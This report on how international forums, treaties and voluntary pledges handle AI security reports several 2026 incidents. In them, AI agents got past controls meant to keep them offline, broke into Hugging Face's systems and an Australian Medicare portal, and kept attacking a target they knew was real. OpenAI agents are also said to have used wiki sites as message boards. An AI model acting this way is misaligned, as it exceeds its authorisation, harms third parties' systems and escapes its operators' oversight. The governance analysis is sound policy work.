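# International multi-stakeholder forums and AI security: standards, norms and binding commitments

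## What AI security means and which forums discuss it

International multi-stakeholder forums are standing or recurring meetings in which governments, companies, technical experts and civil society take part. Several discuss the security of artificial intelligence (AI). The Internet Governance Forum has met every year since 2006 under the United Nations. A series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. These meetings publish declarations, summaries and calls for action, sometimes alongside voluntary pledges from companies, but none of these is legally binding on AI developers.

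The developers that matter most are the few companies able to build *frontier AI*, the usual name for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models can write, program and reason across many subjects. In the summer of 2026 they included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Because the most capable models keep changing, a promise about "frontier AI" covers a different set of models each year. Dangerous abilities can also spread to developers who never made the promise. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other developers' models, including open-source ones, will soon match the hacking abilities that had alarmed the company in its own systems.

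### Four things called AI security

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration recognising "the importance of security in AI systems", according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026). That phrase could mean at least four things.

AI security can mean model protection, which is protecting the model itself from theft and sabotage. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, are the most valuable target because anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. A less serious case came to light in April 2026. Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to a few dozen organisations because of its skill at finding software flaws, but SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a report that outsiders had gained access with the credentials of someone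 who worked for a contractor. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traced the episode to a chain of breaches at outside suppliers. The outsiders used the model, but nobody reported that they had copied its weights. That would have been much more serious, because a company can end unauthorised access by closing an account but has no way to recall a copied file.

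Misuse prevention addresses cases where a model works as designed but a person wants to use it for harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computers or working out how to make a biological or chemical weapon. In September 2026 Microsoft, OpenAI, Alphabet, Anthropic, Amazon and other firms signed a joint letter warning that AI-driven hacking would grow "more widespread and sophisticated" within months, according to the World Economic Forum's *Tech giants call for collective cyber defence action, and other cybersecurity news* (2026). The letter is a forecast and documents no particular attack. Its remedies include giving more defenders AI with hacking skills, which several signatories make, so the warning should be checked against independent evidence, though not dismissed.

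An AI agent is a model that can run programs, browse websites and log in to services on its own. Agent containment means keeping it within what its operator authorised. Containment can fail even when there is no thief or malicious user. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking up figures on public medical spending entered a part of an Australian government website that was closed to it, although nobody had told it to break in.

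AI security also includes military and international security, meaning how armed forces use AI and how this affects relations between states. Governments have been negotiating in Geneva over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, and in late November 2026 they extended those talks only until 2028, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. Most of the forums that AI companies attend leave this subject out. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Global Dialogue that it dealt only with civilian AI, but complained that "AI does not respect that line" (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Armies do buy the same models and chips, but the diplomatic tracks are separate, so multi-stakeholder forums can address developers mainly on model protection, misuse and agent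 containment.

The vocabulary has also shifted under political pressure. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test frontier models, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers wanted to stress crime, cyberattacks and weapons, and to distance the institute from disputes over bias or free speech. The institute still examines how models themselves behave. On 4 August 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, which many researchers would call a "safety" problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges the episode. The UN kept the older word, calling its November 2026 meeting in Barbados the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. The same risk can therefore appear under "safety" in one forum's papers and "security" in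 another's.

### The agent incidents of 2026

Agent containment became a matter for prime ministers in 2026, through a run of incidents that the developers themselves mostly disclosed.

The largest involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to the intrusion the next day and disclosed its part on 21 July. According to OpenAI, an internal research model that it never meant to release was responsible for most of the activity, and none of its own customers' data was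 affected. The company called the affair a "warning shot", and *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) brought the phrase to a wider audience. An important detail for governance in OpenAI's account is that a team inside the company had seen agents reach the internet against the rules in late May, but the people who handled a related security alert on 5 July did not understand what that meant.

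Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, attributes them to a misunderstanding with a testing partner. The models' instructions described a sealed simulation, but the test machines had a live internet connection. The company judged this to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. One incident in the report complicates that judgement, because the model recognised that its target was real and continued anyway. In another, a newer model stopped once it understood that the target was real.

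The Australian case came to light last, though it happened before the Hugging Face break-in. On 18 June an OpenAI agent got around the blocks on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI discovered this in August, during the review that followed the Hugging Face break-in, and notified the Australian government on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public two weeks later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The damage seems to have been slight. OpenAI said that the agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no sign of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime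 minister called the impact "relatively minor".

These accounts come largely from the companies whose systems misbehaved. The Hugging Face case has had the most outside scrutiny, since two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour on the same day as OpenAI's report. The total number of such incidents is unknown, because discovery depends on a developer looking for them and choosing to disclose them, or on a victim noticing. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

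### Why the matter crosses borders

The Medicare case shows the difficulty. The company was American, the website was Australian, and the Australian government learned of the intrusion nearly three months later, through an email to a public mailbox for security reports. Albanese called both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI said it had needed the time to validate the facts. Australia set up a taskforce to consider whether the agent's actions broke Australian law and whether that law suits the problem. In a smaller case, Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site, and OpenAI then admitted that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards.

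Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, argues that a few places develop the models but the risks can spread anywhere. Countries differ enormously in their ability to respond. Gill cited World Bank figures, repeated in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, thought an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank, but Barbados would probably struggle to collect the money alone.

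This establishes that countries without AI laboratories have a stake in how the laboratories behave, but not quite that they need an international forum. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American companies, so a strict American law could regulate them without one, and Australia can try to apply its own criminal code. The case for international talks rests partly on doubts about both routes, since the home state may decline to regulate and the injured state may lack the means to enforce its laws. It also rests on disagreement between governments and companies, who have reached no consensus on the risks, the safeguards, or who should set them, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

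### Who is in the room and who adopts the text

Participants use the word "forum" loosely, and the differences between the bodies matter for what they can achieve.

A multilateral body, such as the UN General Assembly with its 193 members, has only states as members, and they make the decisions. The political scientist John Ruggie defined multilateralism as coordination among three or more states under general principles "which specify appropriate conduct for a class of actions". A standards organisation brings together technical experts to write documents with testable requirements. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, run a joint committee on AI, and the European body ETSI has had a committee on securing AI since 2023. An industry club has only companies as members. One example is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.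 Unlike these bodies, a multi-stakeholder forum must include governments, companies, technical experts and civil society.

That test excludes some bodies that use the multi-stakeholder label. The AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecommunications agency launched in July 2026, has about forty members from governments, business and international organisations. *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* (Munga, 2026) calls it multi-stakeholder, but civil society and academics have no seats. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes an open letter protesting their exclusion. The Partnership on AI also fails the test because its members come from industry, universities, media and non-profit groups, but not governments.

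The AI summits are harder to classify because companies and researchers attend, but governments adopt the declarations. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that AI diplomacy generally looks multi-stakeholder, with a seemingly blurred line between states and other participants, but that states still decide the agenda, conduct the negotiations and control what happens afterwards. His claim is persuasive for official declarations but fits less well where companies sign in their own name. For example, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security by late November 2026, according to French President Emmanuel Macron, quoted in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

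The table sets four forums with mixed attendance beside one body of each other type.

| Forum | Since | Convener | Who may speak | Who adopts the text | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Governance Forum | 2006 | UN Secretary-General | Anyone who registers, from any group | Nobody; there is no negotiated text | Session reports, summary messages |
| AI summits (Bletchley, Seoul, Paris, New Delhi) | 2023 | Host governments | Invited governments, companies, researchers, civil society | Governments; companies sign their own pledges | Declarations, voluntary commitments |
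| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 2025; first met 2026 | UN General Assembly | All member states, plus other groups | Nobody; the co-chairs write a summary | Co-chairs' summary |
| Bridgetown Special Summit | 2026, one meeting | UN and Barbados | Invited ministers, companies, safety institutes, scientists | The two hosts | A political call |
| UN General Assembly (multilateral) | 1945 | Set up by the UN Charter | Mainly member states | Member states | Resolutions |
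| ISO/IEC committee on AI (standards) | 2017 | ISO and IEC | Experts from national standards bodies | National standards bodies, by vote | Technical standards |
| Frontier Model Forum (industry) | 2023 | Its member companies | Member companies | Member companies | Reports, shared practices |

Two of these forums have recently gained standing. The General Assembly made the Internet Governance Forum permanent in late 2025. The forum will next meet in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026 (HapaKenya, *Kenya to reclaim Global stage as host of 2026 Internet Governance Forum*, 2026). The Global Dialogue drew more than 4,000 participants and representatives of 170 countries to its first session. Tech companies, academics and civil society took part alongside governments (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026).

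Although attendance was wide, security was not every participant's main concern. Organisations and individuals sent in more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva session. Most groups ranked safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), but governments ranked capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack computing power and skills. Governments also had the most formal weight in the Dialogue.

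The Australian think tank ASPI's catalogue of AI governance initiatives lists the Bletchley summits, the Internet Governance Forum's network on AI, and the ISO and ETSI committees as voluntary. This means none of them can adopt rules that developers must follow. Any influence they have on developers is indirect, such as through embarrassment, shared expectations, or texts that legislatures later copy into law.

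It is hard to check whether a forum has influenced developers indirectly, though easy to claim that it has. Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, citing that disclosure as its reason. If a summit in June had called on all developers to carry out such reviews, Anthropic's conduct would have matched the summit's text, and the organisers could have counted it as a success even though the company might have done the same thing anyway. Conduct that matches a text is *compliance*, whereas *effectiveness* is change that would not have happened without the text or the forum. Only effectiveness bears on whether a forum that cannot make decisions can still change what developers do, and how one would tell.

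## What makes an international commitment binding

A commitment is binding if it creates a legal duty and breaking that duty has legal consequences. States usually make binding commitments through treaties. Written international rules or promises that create no legal duty are commonly called *soft law*, which includes the summit declarations, company pledges and calls for action described so far. Whether a text is binding is a poor guide to how much it constrains anyone, because a treaty can require almost nothing and a voluntary promise can be specific enough for an outsider to tell when a company has broken it.

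### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, compare international texts on three properties, each of which is a matter of degree.

*Obligation* is the degree to which a text places its parties under a legal duty, so that others can judge their conduct by the rules of international law. The strongest form is an unconditional duty, such as the rule in the treaty on diplomatic relations that embassy archives "shall be inviolable at any time and wherever they may be". Duties that have escape clauses, or that only require parties to try, are weaker. Obligation is weakest when the parties state outright that they intend no legal duty, as governments did in 1992 when they put "Non-Legally Binding" in the title of their principles on forests.

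*Precision* is how clearly a rule specifies what an actor should do. If a rule is vague enough, nobody can determine whether conduct complies with it. A precise rule can still be lenient. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. An instruction to drive slowly might bring them down to 40, but a speed limit of 55 would not change their speed.

*Delegation* is the authority that parties give a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make new rules. It ranges from courts that issue binding decisions down to bargaining among the parties. Where no third party has this authority, the actors that a vague rule is meant to govern mostly interpret it themselves. For example, if AI companies promise "robust" safeguards and no one else has the authority to interpret that promise, each company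 decides what counts as robust.

Drafters can set each property high or low independently of the other two. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to any third party. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer is also binding, yet most of its commitments are general exhortations. Agenda 21, a programme for sustainable development that governments adopted in 1992, creates no legal duty but sets out detailed norms on numerous issues. Such mixtures arise for a political reason, because a government that fears losing control may accept a legal duty only if the wording is loose, or exact wording only if no duty comes with it.

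In practice the properties affect one another. *The Concept of International Delegation* notes that high precision may go with low delegation, since an exact rule leaves an interpreter little to decide. At the 1998 conference that created the International Criminal Court, American negotiators pressed for precise definitions of each crime to limit the court's authority.

Abbott and colleagues call a text "soft" if it is weak on any of the three properties, so a vague treaty is soft in their sense. Most lawyers would call the same treaty hard law because it creates a legal duty. In this report, "soft law" has the lawyers' narrower meaning of texts that create no legal duty. Abbott and colleagues' scheme does not measure whether anyone obeys a text, so a text's rating does not show whether it is effective.

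### Three AI texts compared

The Framework Convention on AI is a treaty of the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the EU. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are promises by AI companies, including a promise to publish safety frameworks for their frontier models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page document that President Donald Trump and executives of six American technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The table rates all three and quotes the text where its wording decides the rating.

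| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention on AI | High in form: an "obligation" on states to "address risks and impacts"; not yet in force | Low: "seek to ensure that, as appropriate for the context" | Low: a conference of the member states would monitor and interpret, without power to punish |
| Seoul company commitments | Low: a voluntary pledge | Mixed: a framework due by a set date, but each company sets its own risk limits | Low: no outside body rules on breaches |
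| White House Accord | Low: "we believe each company should implement" | Mostly low: "robust internal controls", without a definition | Low: "an independent external auditor or evaluator", with no public authority behind it |

The Convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it covers AI security only marginally. Its wording is also loose. For example, states must "seek to ensure that, as appropriate for the context", people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Doughty Street Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention* describes the language as mostly encouragement rather than precise legal rights.

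Two gaps in the Convention's scope matter more for AI developers. It exempts AI systems for national security, and it has what The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* calls a get-out clause for the private sector. States have to address the risks from private companies but can choose how. The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* show how their choices differ. Norway will apply the Convention's principles and obligations to private actors, Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely on the AI Act, which it had already passed. The Convention would therefore change little for a company in the EU. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for national security and most private activity to limit the treaty's effectiveness.

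The Convention is also not in force. By late October 2026, twenty states and the EU had signed it, but only the EU had ratified it, or formally consented to become a party. According to LexBlog, the Convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and then a wait of at least three months. The EU is not a member of the Council, so three members still have to ratify. Because of the three-month wait, the Convention could not have entered into force by the start of December.

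Signing a treaty obliges a state not to defeat its object and purpose before ratification, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) points out. The article draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the Convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of hard law, but for now governments mainly use it to express support for AI rules based on human rights. Some governments may be slow to ratify because this requires parliamentary votes and legal checks. Others may prefer not to set up the conference of member states, whose interpretations could narrow their freedom over an industry they consider strategic. The votes and checks are probably the smaller obstacle, because by mid-September 2026 nine countries and the EU had ratified another Council of Europe convention, which sets up a claims commission for Ukraine, according to European Pravda's *Нидерланды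 ратифицировали конвенцию о компенсационной комиссии для Украины* (2026).

### The "morally binding" Accord

The parties to the White House Accord are one government and six companies from the same country, so strictly speaking it is not international. It is still a useful test case because the signatories include several of the developers that international forums most want to influence, and Trump called it "morally binding".

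Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* sets out the four "layers of controls and audits" that the signatories agreed to. First, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their makers intend. This monitoring should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and controls should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Second, an internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should make its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors should receive all the reports and see that the company acts on them. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws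 or regulations".

Five chief executives signed alongside Trump: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, xAI's Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. Hindustan Times reported that several executives attended without signing, including Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir.

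The sharpest criticism of the wording came from a former official of CFIUS, the US government committee that screens foreign investment for security risks. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the official points out that the companies only "believe" that each of them "should" have the four layers. A government lawyer would replace both words with "will" or "shall" because nobody can prove such a statement false. The Accord uses "will" only near the end, where the companies promise to hold meetings.

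This is mostly right, although the Accord also states that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which is closer to a promise than to an opinion. The word "shall" alone would not have made the Accord binding. CFIUS agreements bind companies because a statute gives the committee authority over them, but no such statute covers the Accord.

The same statute requires CFIUS agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The Accord is weak on verification. Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, complained that "alignment" and "robust internal controls" have no definition or measure, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. The auditor would assess whether controls operate "as intended", a standard the company sets for itself. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that no government appoints the auditor and that there is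 no single testing method. The findings go to the company's own board. The Accord also has no penalties and no supervising agency to enforce it. Its clause on hacking is more exact than the rest, and an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face in July would plainly breach it.

Whether the Accord is effective depends on what the companies were doing before they signed it. *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile commentary from AI Central, argues that every frontier laboratory already had safety teams, external evaluations and board oversight. If so, the signatories complied on the day they signed, without changing anything. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's controls had not prevented the break-ins earlier in the year, so a company that took the hacking clause seriously would have to do more than before.

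Supporters can point to the external audit, which National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* compares to the independent testing that banks and public companies routinely accept, on the principle that managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. Six competitors have now endorsed that principle in writing. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, goes further, saying they committed to embed outside experts in their development process. The text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) promises only a partnership with an auditor or evaluator.

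Abbott and colleagues treat legal obligation as different in kind from an obligation that rests on morality alone. A company that breaks the Accord can expect criticism, and perhaps distrust from customers, but the Accord gives nobody a legal claim against the company. The Accord is therefore an ordinary voluntary commitment, even though the president calls it "morally binding".

### The case for leaving commitments non-binding

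Scholars have defended soft law on grounds that do not depend on the quality of the White House Accord. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, argue that governments, companies and activists often have good reasons to prefer it. In 1991, the political scientist Charles Lipson had similarly argued that informal agreements let states act quickly, avoid ratification and stay free to revise the terms.

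The Accord's most obvious advantage is speed. Amodei published his call for slower AI development in mid-September 2026 and signed the Accord before the end of the month. The Council of Europe adopted its Convention in May 2024 and was still collecting ratifications two and a half years later, by which time companies had released several generations of models. However, the Accord's speed came at the expense of its content. Amodei had asked for regulation requiring transparency, outside audits and permanent evaluators inside the companies. The Accord kept the audits but made them voluntary, and it included no commitment to slow development.

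Non-binding texts also attract more participants. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025) attributes this to the lack of built-in consequences for non-compliance, and adds that companies and civil society can take part as well as states. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, has a non-binding recommendation on AI ethics that applies to all 194 of its member states, while the Convention has 21 signatories. But if non-compliance has no consequences, a signature is weak evidence that the signatory intends to act. The lack of consequences does not guarantee participation either, since the heads of Amazon and Microsoft were at the White House and did not sign.

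A third argument is that soft texts are easier to revise, which matters because a frontier model may be ordinary within a year. A group of companies can update a list of dangerous capabilities at its next meeting without the approval of national parliaments, though it can weaken the list just as easily. Treaties can also allow for change if their drafters plan for it. Governments adopted a vague convention on protecting the ozone layer in 1985, then added precise and binding rules two years later in the Montreal Protocol.

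Finally, governments and companies may promise more when falling short carries no legal penalty. Agenda 21, for example, probably could not have been so detailed if it had been binding. But negotiators may still choose to promise little even when an agreement is not binding. AI Central complains that the Accord asks for less than any of its signatories had publicly demanded in the weeks before, when they were calling for binding federal oversight.

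Soft law, such as a non-binding declaration, can also become binding. It may shape what states do and expect of one another until the practice becomes customary law, or it may lead to a treaty. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was an aspirational text in 1948, and the UN turned much of it into binding obligations in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1966. Most people worried about AI agents would consider eighteen years too long to wait.

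### The case for binding commitments

Defenders of treaties usually argue first that ratification makes a government's promise more credible, because the government has to persuade its own legislature. The European Parliament consented to the AI Convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Summit pledges don't need a legislature's approval. But the credibility comes from ratification, and governments can get publicity by signing a treaty without ratifying it. The United States and Britain signed the Convention on the day it opened for signature in September 2024, and neither had ratified it two years later.

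Binding law also provides remedies. If a treaty had required every state to prevent its companies' AI agents from breaking into other governments' systems, Australia could have claimed that the United States had breached it after an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal. Under the general rules Abbott and colleagues describe, a state responsible for an injury must make reparation, preferably by restoring the earlier situation, and otherwise with money or an apology. If it refuses, the injured state may take proportionate countermeasures, such as suspending benefits it had granted to the responsible state.

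These remedies are of limited use to a small country. The injured state or its citizens normally have to exhaust the legal remedies in the other country first, and a court can hear the dispute only if both states have accepted its authority. Countermeasures favour powerful states. Barbados would put little pressure on the United States by suspending trade benefits. Still, a legal claim forces the accused government to argue about the text and the facts rather than simply plead its own interests. Without such a claim, Australia could only complain about OpenAI's conduct.

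One argument for binding commitments is that they survive a change of government. President Joe Biden obtained voluntary pledges from AI companies in 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write them, told Sanger that the administration knew they would not be enough, so Biden followed up with an executive order. Trump revoked it after taking office. An executive order binds federal agencies, but the next president can undo it. Leaving a treaty tends to be slower and more conspicuous.

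States sometimes leave binding treaties, though. Russia announced in October 2025 that it was withdrawing from the Council of Europe's convention against torture, and after a year's notice it ceased to be a party on 1 November 2026, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia formally leaves Council of Europe's anti-torture convention* (2026). Even before that, the convention's inspectors could not visit because the Russian authorities would not cooperate. Meanwhile, the content of Biden's voluntary pledges lasted longer than his order. Sanger finds that Trump's Accord closely resembles them, probably because the companies had never objected to the approach.

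Neither side of this debate is entirely right, and for AI developers the choice between treaty and pledge may matter less than how exact the terms are and whether an outsider checks compliance. Treaties bind states, and they affect a company only when a state makes or enforces its own law. A voluntary promise with exact terms and an outside inspector free to publish their findings could constrain a developer more than the Convention does at present. But if a developer refuses to promise anything, a government has to use binding law to constrain it.

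### Signing a treaty at a forum that cannot adopt one

A forum without decision-making power can still help make binding law, because adopting a treaty, which settles its final text, is separate from signing it. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopted the AI Convention in May 2024, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *First binding international treaty on use of AI* (2024). Irish Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI* reports that the first ten signatories signed it that September at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius.

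A conference can host the signing of a treaty without having the power to adopt one. On 14 October 2026, eight states and the EU signed a protocol on confiscating criminal assets during the Octopus Conference, the Council of Europe's annual meeting on cybercrime, according to UA.News' *Monaco has signed the Council of Europe Protocol* (2026). An AI summit or the Internet Governance Forum could host the signing of an AI security treaty that states had negotiated elsewhere.

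When a treaty is signed at a forum, its legal force comes entirely from the consent of each state and would be the same if the minister had signed in private. The host provides a date and an audience, which may greatly help officials persuade a minister to sign. To credit their forum with the treaty, organisers would need to show that it led to signatures, or preferably ratifications, that would not otherwise have happened.

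## What forums produce when they discuss but do not decide

Governments created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in 2005 because they could not agree on who should run the internet. At the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference that ended in Tunis that November, many of them objected to the United States' special authority over the domain name system, the directory that matches website names to the numerical addresses of computers. Some wanted an intergovernmental body to take over that authority, but the United States refused. The compromise left the existing arrangements in place and gave the dissatisfied governments an annual meeting where they could continue the debate.

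### How the Internet Governance Forum works

Two paragraphs of the summit's closing document, the Tunis Agenda, define the forum. In paragraph 72, the summit asks the UN Secretary-General to convene it for "multi-stakeholder policy dialogue" and lists twelve tasks. Most involve discussion or sharing information, such as discussing policies for the internet's security and stability, putting organisations with overlapping work in touch, and spotting new problems early. The most ambitious is to "make recommendations" where appropriate. Under paragraph 77, the forum has "no oversight function", does not replace existing institutions, takes no part in the technical running of the internet, and is a "non-binding process". On the three scales that Abbott and colleagues use, its output carries no obligation and no delegation, however precise the wording.

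Each year, the Multistakeholder Advisory Group begins by consulting the public and choosing a few themes. The Secretary-General appoints its roughly forty members from governments, companies, civil society and the technical community. The secretariat then invites anyone to propose a session, and usually receives hundreds of proposals. The group scores them on criteria such as relevance and speaker diversity, then meets to choose the programme. Choosing sessions is the main power anyone has in the forum, since most sessions start as proposals that need the group's approval.

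After the meeting, the session organisers file reports, and the secretariat condenses the discussions into a few pages of "messages" on each theme. Participants can comment on a draft, but nobody votes on the messages or signs them. Because the messages commit no government or company to anything, governments have no need to fight the ones they dislike. The forum can therefore publish quickly and on almost any subject, but everyone can ignore the result. In 2022 the Secretary-General added a Leadership Panel of well-known people, partly to carry the forum's messages to those with the power to act on them, presumably because he thought the messages were not reaching them otherwise.

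The forum's mandate first ran for five years. The General Assembly renewed it for five more in 2010 and for ten in 2015, then made the forum permanent in December 2025, at the end of WSIS+20, the twenty-year review of the Tunis summit. Supporters no longer have to argue periodically over whether the forum should exist, and planning and raising money are easier. The change gives the forum no new authority, because the limits in paragraph 77 still apply.

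### What the forum has contributed on AI security

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) does its continuing work on AI through its Policy Network on AI, which anyone can join through a mailing list. The forum's *IGF Policy Network on AI* lists four subjects the network has worked on since 2023: liability, the compatibility of different countries' AI rules, environmental sustainability, and labour rights. The list does not include model theft, misuse or agent containment. The network published reports in 2023 and 2024, and in 2025 it concentrated on making AI governance more inclusive and on its own role in doing so. Its main session at the forum's June 2025 meeting in Norway covered inequality, data sovereignty (a country's control over data about its people) and the coherence of regulation.

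Liability is the subject closest to AI security. Liability rules determine who pays when an AI system does damage, the question Mia Mottley raised about an agent that hacks a Barbadian bank. The network took up this question three years before the incidents that made it urgent for prime ministers, so in this case the forum spotted a problem early, as the Tunis Agenda calls for. But when Australia faced an actual intrusion, it set up its own taskforce to examine its own law.

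The forum has also been a place to consult people about a text being drafted elsewhere. In October 2023 Japan hosted the IGF in Kyoto while it held the presidency of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies that was drafting a code of conduct for AI developers. Japan's prime minister used the meeting to seek views on that work. The G7's code, published later that month, recommended that developers secure their model weights. It would be difficult to show that any remark in Kyoto altered the code, but the example shows how such a forum could matter to AI security without deciding anything, if the people drafting a text attend and listen.

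Timing has also been a problem. The forum held no annual meeting in the eighteen months between Norway and Nairobi, so by the start of December 2026 it had not yet discussed that year's agent incidents at an annual meeting, and there were no Nairobi messages to assess.

### ICANN and the IETF, which do decide

It would be easy to conclude that a forum open to everyone can never decide anything. Two older internet bodies show otherwise.

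The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a non-profit corporation in California that has coordinated the domain name system since 1998. Companies, engineers, internet users and civil society groups develop its policies, and its board adopts them. Governments sit on an advisory committee. The board has to take their advice seriously but can reject it, which is the reverse of how the UN works.

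ICANN's power comes from contracts. A company normally needs an agreement with ICANN to run a domain ending such as "com" or to be accredited to sell names under it. These agreements oblige the company to follow certain policies that ICANN adopts later, including ones the company argued against. For example, since 1999 a trademark owner has been able to file a complaint against someone who registered its name in bad faith. If an outside panel upholds the complaint, the seller of the name has to transfer or cancel it unless the person who registered it quickly goes to court. A seller that refused could lose its accreditation, and with it much of its business.

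The contracts get their force from the root zone, the master list of domain endings that almost every computer on the internet relies on. Anyone can publish a rival list, but hardly anybody would use it. ICANN also got its position from the US government, managing the system under an agreement with the Department of Commerce, which kept an oversight role until 2016.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has no such contracts. Officials, company engineers and activists can join its mailing lists, but they take part as individuals, and governments have no seats. Its working groups proceed by "rough consensus", which a chair judges without a formal vote. Nobody has to follow the resulting documents, but companies mostly do, because a browser that handles encryption differently from everyone else's servers cannot open their pages.

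Even then, the pressure often comes from the companies that use the standard. In October 2018 Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced that their browsers would stop supporting two outdated versions of the protocol that encrypts web traffic. The IETF had already published better versions, but it did not formally retire the old ones until March 2021. Website owners who upgraded in 2019 were probably responding more to the risk of losing visitors than to the IETF.

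Frontier AI has nothing quite like either arrangement. OpenAI does not need an entry in anyone's master list to train a model, and a model works with other software equally well whether or not its weights are well protected. Agents may be a partial exception because they have to log in to other people's services. If enough websites turned away agents that did not identify themselves in a standard way, developers would have a commercial reason to comply. The IGF could discuss such a standard, but it would not start to affect developers until websites began refusing access.

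### The UN Global Dialogue and its scientific panel

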